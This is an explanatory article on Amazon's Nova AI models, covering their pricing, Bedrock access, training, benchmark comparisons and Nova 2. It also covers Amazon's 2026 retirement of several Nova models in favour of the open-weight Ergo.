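# Amazon's 2026 wind-down of most Nova AI models and its move to one frontier model

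## What are Amazon Nova and Bedrock, and what happened in 2026?

Amazon Nova is a family of AI models that Amazon launched in December 2024 and sells through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In March 2026, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, the company moved four of them to "Legacy", its official status for models due to be retired. On 28 July, Business Insider reported that Amazon had stopped developing most of its flagship Nova models and was focusing on one new model. The four Legacy models had end dates in September. On 1 December, Amazon released the new model, Ergo, without the Nova name.

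Through AWS, Amazon rents out computing power and hosts other companies' AI models, many of which compete with Nova. Amazon also designs its own AI chips, the Trainium line, and builds its own models. Forrester's *What we saw at AWS re:Invent 2025* compared AWS to a grocery store for AI models, with Nova as the store brand. The comparison fits because AWS also charges for the use of other companies' models.

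AWS holds its annual conference, re:Invent, in Las Vegas around the start of December. Amazon announced Nova 2, the second generation of its models, at the 2025 conference (Amazon, 2025) and Ergo at the 2026 conference (Mzekandaba, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*, 2026).

### Models, tokens and prices

Nova Premier, Ergo and their competitors are foundation models. AWS's *Key terminology*, a glossary for Bedrock customers, defines a foundation model as one with many parameters, trained on a large amount of varied data so that it can serve many purposes. The same model might summarise contracts for one customer and write software for another.

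Parameters are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program runs the model on many examples and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to improve the model's predictions. After training, the parameters stay fixed unless someone trains the model further, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers include the number of parameters in a model's name, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion.

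Language models read and write text in tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word (such as the ending "-ed"), a punctuation mark or a common phrase. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, according to Tech Economy.

Tokens are also the unit of sale. AWS sets one price per million input tokens, meaning the text that the customer sends, and another per million output tokens, meaning the text that the model writes. Output usually costs several times as much. Suppose a company wants summaries of 1,000 reports. Each report runs to 3,000 tokens and each summary to 500, so the whole job takes 3 million input tokens and half a million output tokens. The bill depends heavily on the model:

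| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | $0.035 | $0.14 | $0.18 |
| Ergo, on Bedrock | $1.00 | $3.00 | $4.50 |
| Nova Premier | $2.50 | $12.50 | $13.75 |

The Nova Micro prices are from the family's launch and come from *Competitive Performance, Competitive Prices*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Premier prices come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards customers' requests to the companies that host a model. The Ergo prices come from *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison on ModelIndex.ai. With Premier, the summaries cost $6.25 and the reports cost $7.50, although the reports contain six times as many tokens.

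Actual bills also depend on discounts. For some models, AWS charges half price for batch work, where the customer submits many requests together and does not need the answers immediately. An agent, which is a program that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task in steps, tends to send much of the same text with every call. A host can store the model's work on that text and charge less for it the next time. OpenRouter lists this "cache" price for Premier at $0.625 per million tokens, a quarter of the normal input price.

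A low price per token doesn't guarantee that Ergo is cheaper to use than its rivals, either. Two models may need very different numbers of tokens to finish the same task, and the customer pays for all of them, including those a model uses for reasoning before it answers. Price is still a large part of Ergo's appeal to businesses. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) described the release as Amazon's entry into a race to sell businesses far cheaper AI.

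### What a model can take in and produce

A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images, video or speech. A model can accept modalities that it doesn't produce. Premier, for example, accepts text, images and video but produces only text. Nova Canvas generates images and Nova Reel generates short videos, both from a written description with or without a picture. Nova Sonic responds to speech with speech, and Nova Micro handles only text. Models that work with more than one kind of data are usually called "multimodal", and AWS's *Amazon*, a list of the company's models on Bedrock, uses the term for Premier, Pro and Lite.

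Nova Pro can describe a photograph but cannot generate one, so a customer who loses Canvas cannot use Pro as a replacement. Pricing also depends on modality. At launch, Canvas cost between 4 and 8 cents per image, depending on size, with no per-token charge.

A model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account in a single request. Premier's holds one million, enough for several long books or a large body of program code. AWS's documentation page for the model, *Nova Premier*, lists an output limit of 25,000 tokens per response. Filling the window is expensive by the standards of the table above, since one full request costs $2.50 before any output. The size of the window can also depend on the host. Bedrock offers Ergo with a window of 1.05 million tokens, while another host, Featherless, offers the same model with 262,000.

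### Fine-tuning and distillation

Customers often want a model that suits their own work better than the general version. One way to get one is fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model's parameters through further training. The customer supplies labelled examples, each pairing an input with the output the model should have given. For example, an insurer might supply several thousand old claims, each labelled with the category its staff chose. The resulting custom model belongs to the customer's account. For customers who pay by use, AWS charges the same price per token for a custom Nova model as for the ordinary version.

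Retrieval augmented generation is a lighter method that does not change the model's parameters. A program searches the customer's documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, the text sent to the model. The choice between the two methods matters when a customer changes models, because documents and prompts can be moved fairly easily but fine-tuning cannot. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters of one particular model, and those adjustments do not work in another. The customer can keep the training examples, but must pay to train the new model on them and then check the result.

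Distillation trains a small model to do some of a large one's work. The customer starts with a set of prompts typical of the task. The large model, or teacher, answers them, and those answers become the training examples for a smaller model, the student. The customer then uses the student, which runs faster and costs far less. The student will not match the teacher on every task, but it may come close on a narrow one.

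This was one of Premier's main uses. When the model went on general sale in April 2025, AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks* (2025) promoted it both for direct use and as the company's best teacher. The students were the smaller Nova models, Pro, Lite and Micro, according to Neowin's *Amazon unveils Nova Premier, its most advanced yet underwhelming model*. Micro's input tokens cost about a seventieth as much as Premier's and its output tokens about a ninetieth, so a customer with a heavy workload could save money by paying Premier's rates for the training examples and Micro's for everything afterwards. Amazon's guide to Nova, last updated on 22 October 2026, no longer includes Premier and recommends distillation from Nova Pro instead.

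### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are its parameters. The owner of an open-weight model publishes them, and anyone may download and run the model under the terms of a licence. The owner does not have to publish the training data and usually keeps it private. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights private too, and customers can only send requests to a service that the owner controls.

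Unlike the closed Nova models, Ergo is open-weight. Customers can use it on Bedrock or download it from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, to run on their own machines and adapt with their own data (Millward, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, 2026). Other companies may host it too. Two days after the release, ModelIndex.ai listed nine providers. The cheapest, InferenceNet, charged $0.90 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens, 10% less than Amazon charged. OpenRouter lists only one host for Nova Premier.

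The freedom to run a model is less useful to a customer who lacks the hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer or of any single AI chip now in wide use. Formats with fewer bytes per parameter reduce the size but may also reduce quality. Most businesses that want a large open-weight model will still rent it from a host, but they can choose among hosts.

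That choice matters most when a host withdraws a model. Bedrock retires open-weight models as well as closed ones, and it removed this Llama model in July 2026, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. A customer who depended on it could look for another host or run a downloaded copy. Canvas users had neither option in September because only Amazon had the weights.

### How an application uses Bedrock

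Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service through which customers use all these models. It offers more than 100, according to AWS's *Overview*, from Amazon and other companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Customers do not set up or maintain any machines. They reach every model through Bedrock's application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Documentation* presents this shared API as a main selling point, along with tools for customising models and building agents.

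To call a model, a developer typically first obtains a key, a kind of password that identifies the customer's account. The developer's program then sends a request to a Bedrock web address in one of AWS's Regions, which are geographical groups of data centres. The request contains the prompt, the name of the model and a few settings, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may write. Bedrock runs the model, returns the answer and charges the account for the tokens.

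The name in the request is the model ID. Premier's is `amazon.nova-premier-v1:0`, which gives the maker, the model and the version. Developers usually write the ID into an application's code or settings, and an exact match matters because a new version gets a new ID. Nova Reel had two IDs, ending in `v1:0` and `v1:1`.

Bedrock's design makes it fairly easy, in principle, to change from one model to another. Converse, one of several ways to send a request, uses the same format for Premier as for Anthropic's Claude models, so a developer can switch a simple request between them by changing only the model ID. Invoke, another option, requires each maker's own format, so an application built on it needs a little more rewriting. For example, the limit on the length of an answer is called `maxTokens` for Nova and `max_tokens` for Claude.

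When a model reaches its end of life, Bedrock removes it, and requests that use its ID fail. A customer service tool might stop replying, or a website might stop producing pictures, even though nobody has changed its code. Bedrock does not redirect requests to a newer model, so AWS tells customers to update their applications before that date. Automatic replacement would also cause problems, because two models seldom give the same answer to the same prompt, and an application that expects a reply in a certain format can break when it gets a sensible reply in a different one.

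It is hard to say how many applications the Nova retirements put in this position. Amazon reports in its October guide that Nova has more than 50,000 customers, but that figure includes customers of models that remain on sale, and Amazon does not break it down by model.

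## What were the first Nova models, and how good were they?

Amazon released the first five Nova models at its re:Invent conference on 3 December 2024. Micro, Lite and Pro generate text, Canvas generates images and Reel generates videos. In 2025 Amazon added Nova Act, which operates a web browser, on 31 March; the speech model Sonic on 8 April; and Premier, the most capable of the text models, on 30 April. The text models were cheap for their quality and usually quick, but other models already on sale were better at difficult science, mathematics and programming.

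### The text models

All four produce only text. They differ in what they accept, how much of it they can take in at once, and price:

| Model | Released | Accepts | Context window (tokens) | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | December 2024 | Text | 128,000 | $0.035 / $0.14 |
| Lite | December 2024 | Text, images, video | 300,000 | $0.06 / $0.24 |
| Pro | December 2024 | Text, images, video | 300,000 | $0.80 / $3.20 |
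| Premier | April 2025 | Text, images, video | 1,000,000 | $2.50 / $12.50 |

AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova foundation models* recommended Micro for jobs such as summarising, translating and sorting text, and Lite for customer service and questions about documents and pictures. It recommended Pro for harder work, including financial documents and tasks that require the model to call other programs. AWS later promoted Premier for very long documents, large codebases and agents that work through many steps.

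A window of 300,000 tokens holds about half an hour of video. The day after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *First impressions of the new Amazon Nova LLMs* (2024) that the models ignored the soundtrack and treated a video as a series of pictures. He also noted that Lite and Pro accepted more tokens than the standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but far fewer than Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepted two million.

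Amazon planned to catch up in 2025. In its launch press release, Amazon (2024) promised a context window of more than two million tokens early that year, and by mid-2025 a single model that could both accept and produce text, images, audio and video. Premier arrived a month after its own target date with half the promised context window, and no model Amazon released by autumn 2025 could both accept and produce all four kinds of data.

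### How Amazon trained them

Amazon (2025) described its methods in *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, a technical report whose first version dates from 2024. Micro, Lite and Pro are transformers, like most current language models, which means they repeatedly weigh each token against the others in its context. Amazon first pretrained them on a large mixture of text and other data to teach them general patterns of language. The data came from licensed, proprietary, open-source and public sources and covered more than 200 languages, with particular emphasis on 15.

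Amazon then fine-tuned the models in several rounds. It first trained them on instructions paired with good responses. It then collected people's preferences between responses and used them to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how much a person would like an answer. Finally, it used two standard methods to adjust the Nova models towards the answers people preferred. Proximal policy optimisation trains on a reward model's scores, while direct preference optimisation trains on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

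Amazon trained the family on its own first-generation Trainium chips and on two Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H100. Its engineers ran parallel training on the Trainium and Nvidia machines to make sure the resulting models performed equally well. A large training run uses so many chips that failures are routine, and much of the engineering went into recovering from them. Saving a checkpoint, a copy of the work in progress, delayed training by about a second on the H100s and a tenth of a second on Trainium. After a failure, a Trainium cluster resumed training in 6.5 minutes on average. In the best weeks of pretraining, the machines spent 97% of their time on useful work.

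In the report, Amazon did not disclose the models' parameter counts, the number of training tokens, the datasets, or the computing power used for training. It also did not explain how the work was divided between Trainium and Nvidia chips, so the report shows that Trainium could train a Nova model but not how far Amazon depended on it. The missing parameter counts also make the prices harder to interpret. Pro may have been cheap because it was a small model that cost little to run, or because Amazon accepted a thin margin to win customers. An addendum on Premier, published on 30 April 2025, provided none of the missing information.

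### Pro, Lite and Micro against their rivals

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that lets people compare models. For the launch, Amazon took its competitors' scores from their makers' own publications where it could and ran the remaining tests itself. This is how Pro compared with the leading general-purpose models of late 2024:

| | Nova Pro | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) |
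|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.9 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 89.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 46.9 | 48.4 | 55.1 | 58.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 76.6 | 76.6 | 86.5 | 78.3 |
| Short Python programs (HumanEval) | 89.0 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 93.7 |
| College-level questions with images (MMMU) | 61.7 | 69.1 | 65.9 | 70.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 92.1 | 89.8 | 91.7 | 90.2 |
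| Calling other programs (BFCL) | 68.4 | 68.9 | 59.8 | 61.3 |
| Output tokens per second | 100 | 163 | 58 | 57 |
| Price per million tokens, input / output | $0.80 / $3.20 | $2.50 / $10 | $1.25 / $5 | $3 / $15 |

The scores are percentages from Amazon's report, and the versions of the rival models vary slightly from row to row. The speeds were measured by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and the prices are from Willison. Pro was clearly behind Claude on science and behind Gemini on mathematics. It did well at following instructions and calling other programs, which are useful skills for businesses that want to automate office work. It was also strong on video, scoring 41.6% on a test of questions about long YouTube videos, against 33.1% for an earlier version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and 30.8% for GPT-4o.

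Amazon's press release put the results more favourably. Pro was "equal or better" on 17 of 20 benchmarks against GPT-4o, 16 of 21 against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 9 of 20 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to a footnote, Amazon called two models equal whenever the 95% ranges around their scores overlapped. These ranges allow for the fact that a different set of questions would have given slightly different scores. Amazon used a standard formula, in which a model that answers a share *s* of *n* questions correctly has a margin of 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*) either way. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so Pro's score of 89.0% had a margin of 4.8 points.

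Counting two models as equal whenever their ranges overlap is generous. On the science test, Pro's range was 42.3% to 51.5% and Gemini's was 50.5% to 59.7%. The ranges overlap by one point, so the models count as equal even though Gemini scored 8.2 points higher. The usual method is to calculate the margin of error for the difference between the scores. Here that margin is about 6.5 points, so by the usual method Gemini was better.

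The smaller models compared well with their direct competitors. Micro scored 77.6% on general knowledge and 69.3% on mathematics, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B scored 68.1% and 58.7%. Micro also cost about 7% less than Google's model, which Willison had regarded as the cheapest from a large provider until then. Google's model was faster, at 283 tokens per second against Micro's 210, and it accepted a million tokens. Lite cost 40% as much as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and performed about as well, scoring a little lower on general knowledge and a little higher on mathematics.

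### The claim about price

Amazon claimed that Micro, Lite and Pro were at least 75% less expensive than the best models in their classes on Amazon Bedrock, and also the fastest there. This comparison excluded GPT-4o and Gemini, which Bedrock did not offer at the time. Pro's main competitor on Bedrock was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pro's input tokens cost 73% less than Claude's and its output tokens 79% less, so the 75% figure is about right for Pro on a typical mix of the two.

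Nova's advantage was smaller for customers willing to buy from any company. Nova Pro cost 68% less than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was considerably faster. It also cost 36% less than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was better at science and mathematics. Nova Lite was more than 90% cheaper than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku but only 20% cheaper than Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Fortune (2024) reported that some people in the industry argued performance matters more than cost when a company builds an AI application, and that it was unclear whether developers would find Nova good enough to switch. Low prices appeal most to customers with a large volume of simple work. A company that uses a model for a few difficult tasks may save little on tokens and lose much more through wrong answers.

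Willison's trials, which he described as far from comprehensive, fit that division. Lite accurately described a photograph of pelicans for just over a hundredth of a cent, and he calculated that it could describe all 67,771 pictures in his personal library for $9.21. Pro wrote a correct program to load a data file into a database, but when he asked it to convert a long US military budget document into plain formatted text, it stopped around page 9 and missed some of the tables. He was impressed overall, and thought Amazon might have joined the top tier of model providers. His main complaint was that getting permission to use the models on AWS took 17 steps.

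### How Canvas and Reel make images and videos

Canvas and Reel are latent diffusion models. A latent is a compressed version of an image, a set of numbers that records its content in much less space than the full grid of pixels. Working on latents saves a great deal of computation. According to Amazon's report, the process has four steps:

1. A text encoder divides the customer's prompt into tokens and passes them to the diffusion model, to guide what it produces.
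2. The program creates a latent that contains only random noise.
3. The diffusion model removes some of the noise, and repeats this until a clean latent remains.
4. A decoder turns the clean latent into an image or into the frames of a video.

The decoder is half of a variational autoencoder. The other half, the encoder, does the reverse and compresses pictures into latents. Because generation starts from random noise, the same prompt can give a different picture each time. Amazon did not disclose either model's size or how many rounds of noise removal it uses.

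Canvas produced images from 512 to about 2,000 pixels across, up to 4.2 million pixels in total, with aspect ratios from 1:4 to 4:1. Customers could supply a picture for Canvas to imitate in style or layout, or a list of exact colours. They could also repaint part of an existing image by describing that part, extend the image beyond its edges, or remove its background. These functions suited advertising and stock photography, and the stock image company Shutterstock planned to add Canvas to its image generator.

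Reel was more limited. At launch, it took a few minutes to generate a six-second clip at 1,280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames per second. Amazon said it would raise the maximum length to two minutes in the following months. Customers could provide a starting image and choose from more than 20 camera movements, such as a zoom. Both models supported only English prompts and added an invisible watermark to their output to identify it as AI-generated.

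To test Canvas, Amazon hired an outside company whose staff compared pairs of images without knowing which model had made them. On overall quality, they preferred Canvas in 54.5% of comparisons with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and preferred DALL-E 3 in 39.1%. Canvas and Google's Imagen 3 were nearly tied, at 48.2% and 46.5%. Canvas also ranked first among six image models on two automated measures. On the one that checks whether an image matches its prompt, it scored only slightly higher than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 0.897 to 0.891.

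Reel's results were stronger on how well objects and backgrounds kept their shape through a clip. Evaluators preferred it on this measure to Runway's Gen-3 Alpha 67% of the time and to Luma 1.6 almost 75% of the time. Its lead over Luma on general video quality was much narrower, at 51.1% to 45.5%. Amazon chose the competitors and the prompts in all these tests, so the results show that Canvas and Reel were competitive with some well-known products of late 2024, but not how they compared with the wider market.

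### Nova Act and Sonic

Nova Act came from Amazon's new San Francisco lab, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon introduces Nova Act, an AI agent* (2025). The model operates a web browser by clicking, typing and choosing from menus. The first version was a research preview for developers, who used it through a software development kit (SDK), a package of code for building programs with the model.

On its page introducing the preview, Amazon said that the best models completed only 30% to 60% of whole tasks on many web benchmarks, and that agents given a broad goal still needed constant supervision. It therefore asked Act customers to break a task into small commands, such as "search" or "checkout", and to add details, such as telling the agent to refuse the insurance offer. Ordinary program code could handle the steps between commands, including sensitive ones such as entering a password. Amazon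 was already using Act in Alexa+, its voice assistant, to complete tasks on websites that offered no direct connection for other programs.

Amazon tested whether Act could find and use the right element on a page. Act responded correctly to 93.9% of instructions about text on the screen, compared with 90.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 88.3% for OpenAI's browser agent. It also led on icons. On a third test, which covered a range of page elements, it scored 80.5%, about two points behind both competitors. Nova Pro had seemed far ahead in this area in December, when it scored 81.4% on a related test and the previous Claude scored 16.3%. The two tests are not identical, but Amazon appears to have lost most of its lead in less than four months. In July 2025, AWS released a second preview with the security and data controls that large companies expect (AWS, 2025).

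Sonic takes speech as input and replies in speech. Voice applications had usually used one model to turn speech into text, which lost the speaker's tone of voice, a second to write a reply and a third to read it aloud. Sonic does all three jobs in one model, so its reply can reflect how a person sounds as well as what they say. It also detects when the speaker has finished, and stops talking if interrupted. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Sonic* gave a telephone support line as the main example. The model had a context window of 300,000 tokens. Each connection lasted up to eight minutes, after which an application could open a new one and pass on the conversation history. Sonic began with American and British English, and by July 2025 it also handled Spanish, French, Italian and German.

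Sonic was quick and pleasant to listen to. Artificial Analysis found that it took an average of 1.09 seconds to begin replying, compared with 1.18 for OpenAI's equivalent and 1.41 for Google's. In a blind test described in Amazon's technical report on Sonic, listeners compared replies to 200 spoken requests. They preferred Sonic to GPT-4o by 56.9% to 35.7% with an American female voice, but by only 45.8% to 43.0% with a Spanish one. On audiobook recordings in five languages, Sonic got 4.7% of words wrong, compared with 6.6% for OpenAI's best transcription model. VentureBeat had reported a rate of 4.2% for Sonic at launch, before Amazon revised its report in June. Sonic was weaker at calling other programs in response to spoken requests, as it would need to on a support call. It scored 70.5% on this task, below GPT-4o (78.1%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (74.0%).

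### Premier

By the time Premier went on sale, its competitors had moved on as well. In *Amazon Nova Premier: Technical Report and Model Card*, Amazon (2025) compared it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both released earlier that year:

| | Nova Premier | Nova Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 57.1 | 50.0 | 68.0 | 71.4 |
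| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 16.0 | 5.3 | 18.0 | 30.0 |
| Hard programming tasks (BigCodeBench Hard) | 28.1 | 22.3 | 32.8 | 33.1 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.4 | – | 62.3 | 38.0 |
| Reading documents (OCRBench-v2) | 56.9 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 53.4 |
| Calling other programs (BFCL) | 63.7 | 60.8 | 58.6 | 70.3 |
| Output tokens per second | 63 | 150 | 42 | 54 |

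Premier was better than Pro at almost everything. It was the best of the four at reading documents and counting objects in pictures, but well behind on science. In the software test, Claude fixed nearly 50% more faults than Premier, which matters because programming was becoming one of the main commercial uses of AI. AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier* describes the model as equal to or better than its rivals on about half of the benchmarks.

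Even this comparison left out the strongest competition. Amazon tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended reasoning mode, which Premier lacked, turned off. Nerds Chalk's *Amazon Unveils Nova Premier AI Model That Can Handle 1 Million Tokens* noted that Premier trailed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in coding and science. Neowin's headline reflected the same gap, calling the model Amazon's "most advanced yet underwhelming".

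The price advantage had also shrunk. Premier's input tokens cost about three times as much as Pro's, and its output tokens almost four times as much. At the prices Willison had listed in December, Premier was only a sixth cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored higher on science and on fixing software. But an engineer at Slack, which had early access, told AWS that in Slack's tests Premier was faster than other leading models and cost nearly half as much. AWS selected that comment for its announcement, but it may well be accurate for Slack's work, since the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens a model uses.

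### Premier as a teacher

Pro was the teacher for distilling Lite and Micro until Premier arrived. AWS published one measured result for Premier as a teacher. It used Premier to train a version of Pro to choose and correctly call the right tool for a complicated request. The distilled Pro was 20% more accurate at this than ordinary Pro, and AWS reported that it consistently matched Premier.

If that result held for a customer's own task, the customer would get Premier's accuracy at about a third of the price for input and a quarter for output, with answers arriving more than twice as fast. It is hard to judge how likely that is, because AWS did not publish the accuracy of either version of Pro or the number of test requests, and it is unclear whether 20% means 20 percentage points or a fifth more than before. Choosing tools is also a narrow skill with clear right answers, and distillation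 tends to work best on tasks like that.

AWS gave a second example, a system for investment research, but no measurements for it. Premier acted as the supervisor, splitting a question into parts for several copies of Pro, each with access to different financial data, and combining their findings into a report. To cut costs, a customer could distil Premier's work as supervisor into Micro and use Micro in that role instead. Customers who already used Premier on Bedrock could collect the training data by logging their everyday requests.

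### What independent tests found

Outside tests largely confirmed Amazon's published scores. LLMBase's model directory page *Nova Premier 1.0* lists Premier at 56.9% on graduate-level science and 17.3% on competition mathematics, while Amazon reported 57.1% and 16.0%. For Pro, the directory Design for Online lists a science score of 49.9% from Artificial Analysis, while Amazon reported 50.0%.

Premier did much worse on tests that Amazon had not used. Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models, lists independent scores of 7% on a set of hard command-line tasks and 38% on a simulation of customer service for a telephone company. Both tests require an agent to work through many steps, a use AWS had recommended for Premier. On following instructions, Premier scored 91.5% on the older IFEval test in Amazon's report but 36% on the newer and harder IFBench. High scores on IFEval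 had become common by then and were little help in predicting which model would follow unfamiliar instructions well.

Artificial Analysis combines ten tests into an Intelligence Index. When Nova 2 appeared in December 2025, Nova Premier scored 32 on the index and the leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 73, according to *Amazon Steps Forward*, an article by DeepLearning.AI. Artificial Analysis later changed the tests, so scores from different versions of the index are not comparable.

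The newer version gives the clearest independent check on Amazon's claim about price and performance. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Nova Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gave Pro a score of 13, while similar models averaged 22. Pro was still cheap, with prices 60% below the group's average, but it was now among the weakest models in its class. Many of the other models were newer. Amazon had kept Pro's price at its December 2024 level while other companies offered better models for similar money, so customers had much less reason to choose Pro in 2026 than at its launch.

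## What did Nova 2 add in December 2025?

Amazon announced Nova 2, a second generation of four models, at re:Invent on 2 December 2025. Lite and Pro could reason through a problem before answering, Sonic was a new version of the speech model, and Omni was Amazon's first model to produce both text and images. Amazon also launched Nova Forge, which let companies train their own versions of Nova, and turned Nova Act from a research preview into a regular AWS service. The new models were far better than Premier. Pro beat the leading models on a few tests but trailed them in science and programming.

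| Model | Accepts | Produces | Status at launch | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | Text, images, video | Text | General sale | $0.30 / $2.50 |
| Nova 2 Pro | Text, images, video, speech | Text | Preview | $1.25 / $10 |
| Nova 2 Sonic | Speech, text | Speech, text | General sale | $3 / $12 for speech |
| Nova 2 Omni | Text, images, video, speech | Text, images | Preview | $0.30 / $2.50 for text |

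The prices come from *Amazon Steps Forward*. Omni's images cost $40 per million output tokens, much more than its text. Amazon said all four models have context windows of up to a million tokens, but Artificial Analysis' *Nova 2.0 Pro Preview* lists 256,000 for Pro.

### Reasoning in Lite and Pro

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. This usually improves accuracy on hard problems, but the customer waits longer and pays for more output tokens. Amazon calls its version "extended thinking". It is off by default in Lite, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova 2 Lite, a fast, cost-effective reasoning model*, and developers who turn it on choose a low, medium or high budget. They can leave it off for a chatbot that tells customers a shop's opening hours. AWS's example of a problem that needs it was planning a delivery network with five warehouses, 12 distribution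 centres and 200 shops.

Nova 2 Pro scored 42 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index without reasoning and 62 with reasoning set to medium. Nova Premier had scored 32, so reasoning accounted for about two thirds of the 30-point improvement.

Lite and Pro also had two built-in tools. Web grounding searches the internet and cites what it finds, and the code interpreter runs programs the model writes, for example to do a calculation.

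In its technical report on Nova 2, Amazon presented Lite as better than Premier at multi-step work, at a seventh of the cost and up to five times the speed. Premier was slightly better at finding the right element on a screen (86.2% to 83.3%), but Lite was well ahead in mathematics, science and software, so customers had little reason to choose Premier. However, Lite cost five times as much as the first Nova Lite for input and about ten times as much for output. Customers who used the old model to sort emails or caption photographs would have paid more for abilities they didn't need.

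### How Lite and Pro compared with their rivals

These are the results that Amazon published for the two models, for Premier and for Pro's main competitors:

| | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite | Nova 2 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 56.9 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 17.3 | 91.0 | 92.3 | 87.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
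| Following instructions (IFBench) | 36.2 | 70.8 | 80.2 | 57.3 | 72.9 | 70.4 |
| Telephone company customer service (τ²-bench) | 38.3 | 76.0 | 92.7 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 87.1 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.4 | 53.6 | 61.5 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 1.0) | 11.3 | 32.5 | 41.3 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 56.3 |
| College-level questions with images (MMMU-Pro) | 52.4 | 61.8 | 63.5 | 69.0 | 76.0 | 81.0 |

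In its launch statement, Amazon said Pro equalled or beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks, GPT-5.1 on 8 of 16 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 8 of 18. Lite did better against smaller models, by Amazon's count equalling or beating Claude Haiku 4.5 on 13 of 15, GPT-5 Mini on 11 of 17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14 of 18. The rivals' scores are again a mix of published results and Amazon's own tests.

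Nova 2 Pro was strongest at following instructions and handling customer service. It tied for first with Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 Thinking on the telephone company tasks of a customer service benchmark, according to Artificial Analysis, which tested all the models the same way. On the same benchmark's retail tasks, it was level with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On the airline tasks, it scored 65.2%, behind GPT-5.1 at 72.4%.

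Nova 2 was clearly weaker than Claude at fixing software faults. Amazon's summary gave Pro's score as 70.0%, but that required extra computing during the test and Amazon's internal agent software. Without them, Pro scored 61.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% in an ordinary run and 82.0% with extra computing. Lite fixed 53.6% of the faults, against 73.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Pro cost four times as much as Lite but was barely better at science and mathematics, so its higher price made most sense for agents.

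Independent results were close to Amazon's. Artificial Analysis measured Pro at 78.5% on graduate-level science and 89.0% on competition mathematics, both on the medium setting. At launch, it had not tested the high setting. Pro's index score of 62 was nearly double Premier's but 11 points below Gemini 3 Pro Preview's.

Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's AGI organisation and left the company weeks later, argued that such comparisons were worth little. "None of these benchmarks are real," he said in *Amazon's bet that AI benchmarks don't matter*. He thought a fair test would require every company to use the same training data and would keep the questions completely secret. Leaked questions are a real problem, but the argument was also convenient for Amazon, whose existing flagship ranked 79th on LMArena shortly before the launch. LMArena's users write their own prompts and vote between the answers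 of two unnamed models, so its ranking is harder to dismiss on these grounds.

### Speech in Sonic

Like its predecessor, Nova 2 Sonic took spoken input and generated spoken replies directly. It added Hindi and Portuguese, for a total of seven languages, and let users switch between talking and typing in one conversation. It could also run tasks in the background, so a caller could ask it to book a flight and then change the subject while the booking went through. Its context window grew from 300,000 tokens to a million, which let it keep track of much longer conversations.

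Amazon again paid an outside company to find out which replies listeners preferred. With ties counted as half a win, Sonic's American male voice had a win rate of 53.9% against OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, and its Spanish male voice reached 68.4%. The two models were almost even in German. Listeners preferred OpenAI's model in Hindi and Portuguese, where Sonic's male voices had win rates of 42.4% and 26.3%. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Live, Sonic won in every language except Portuguese.

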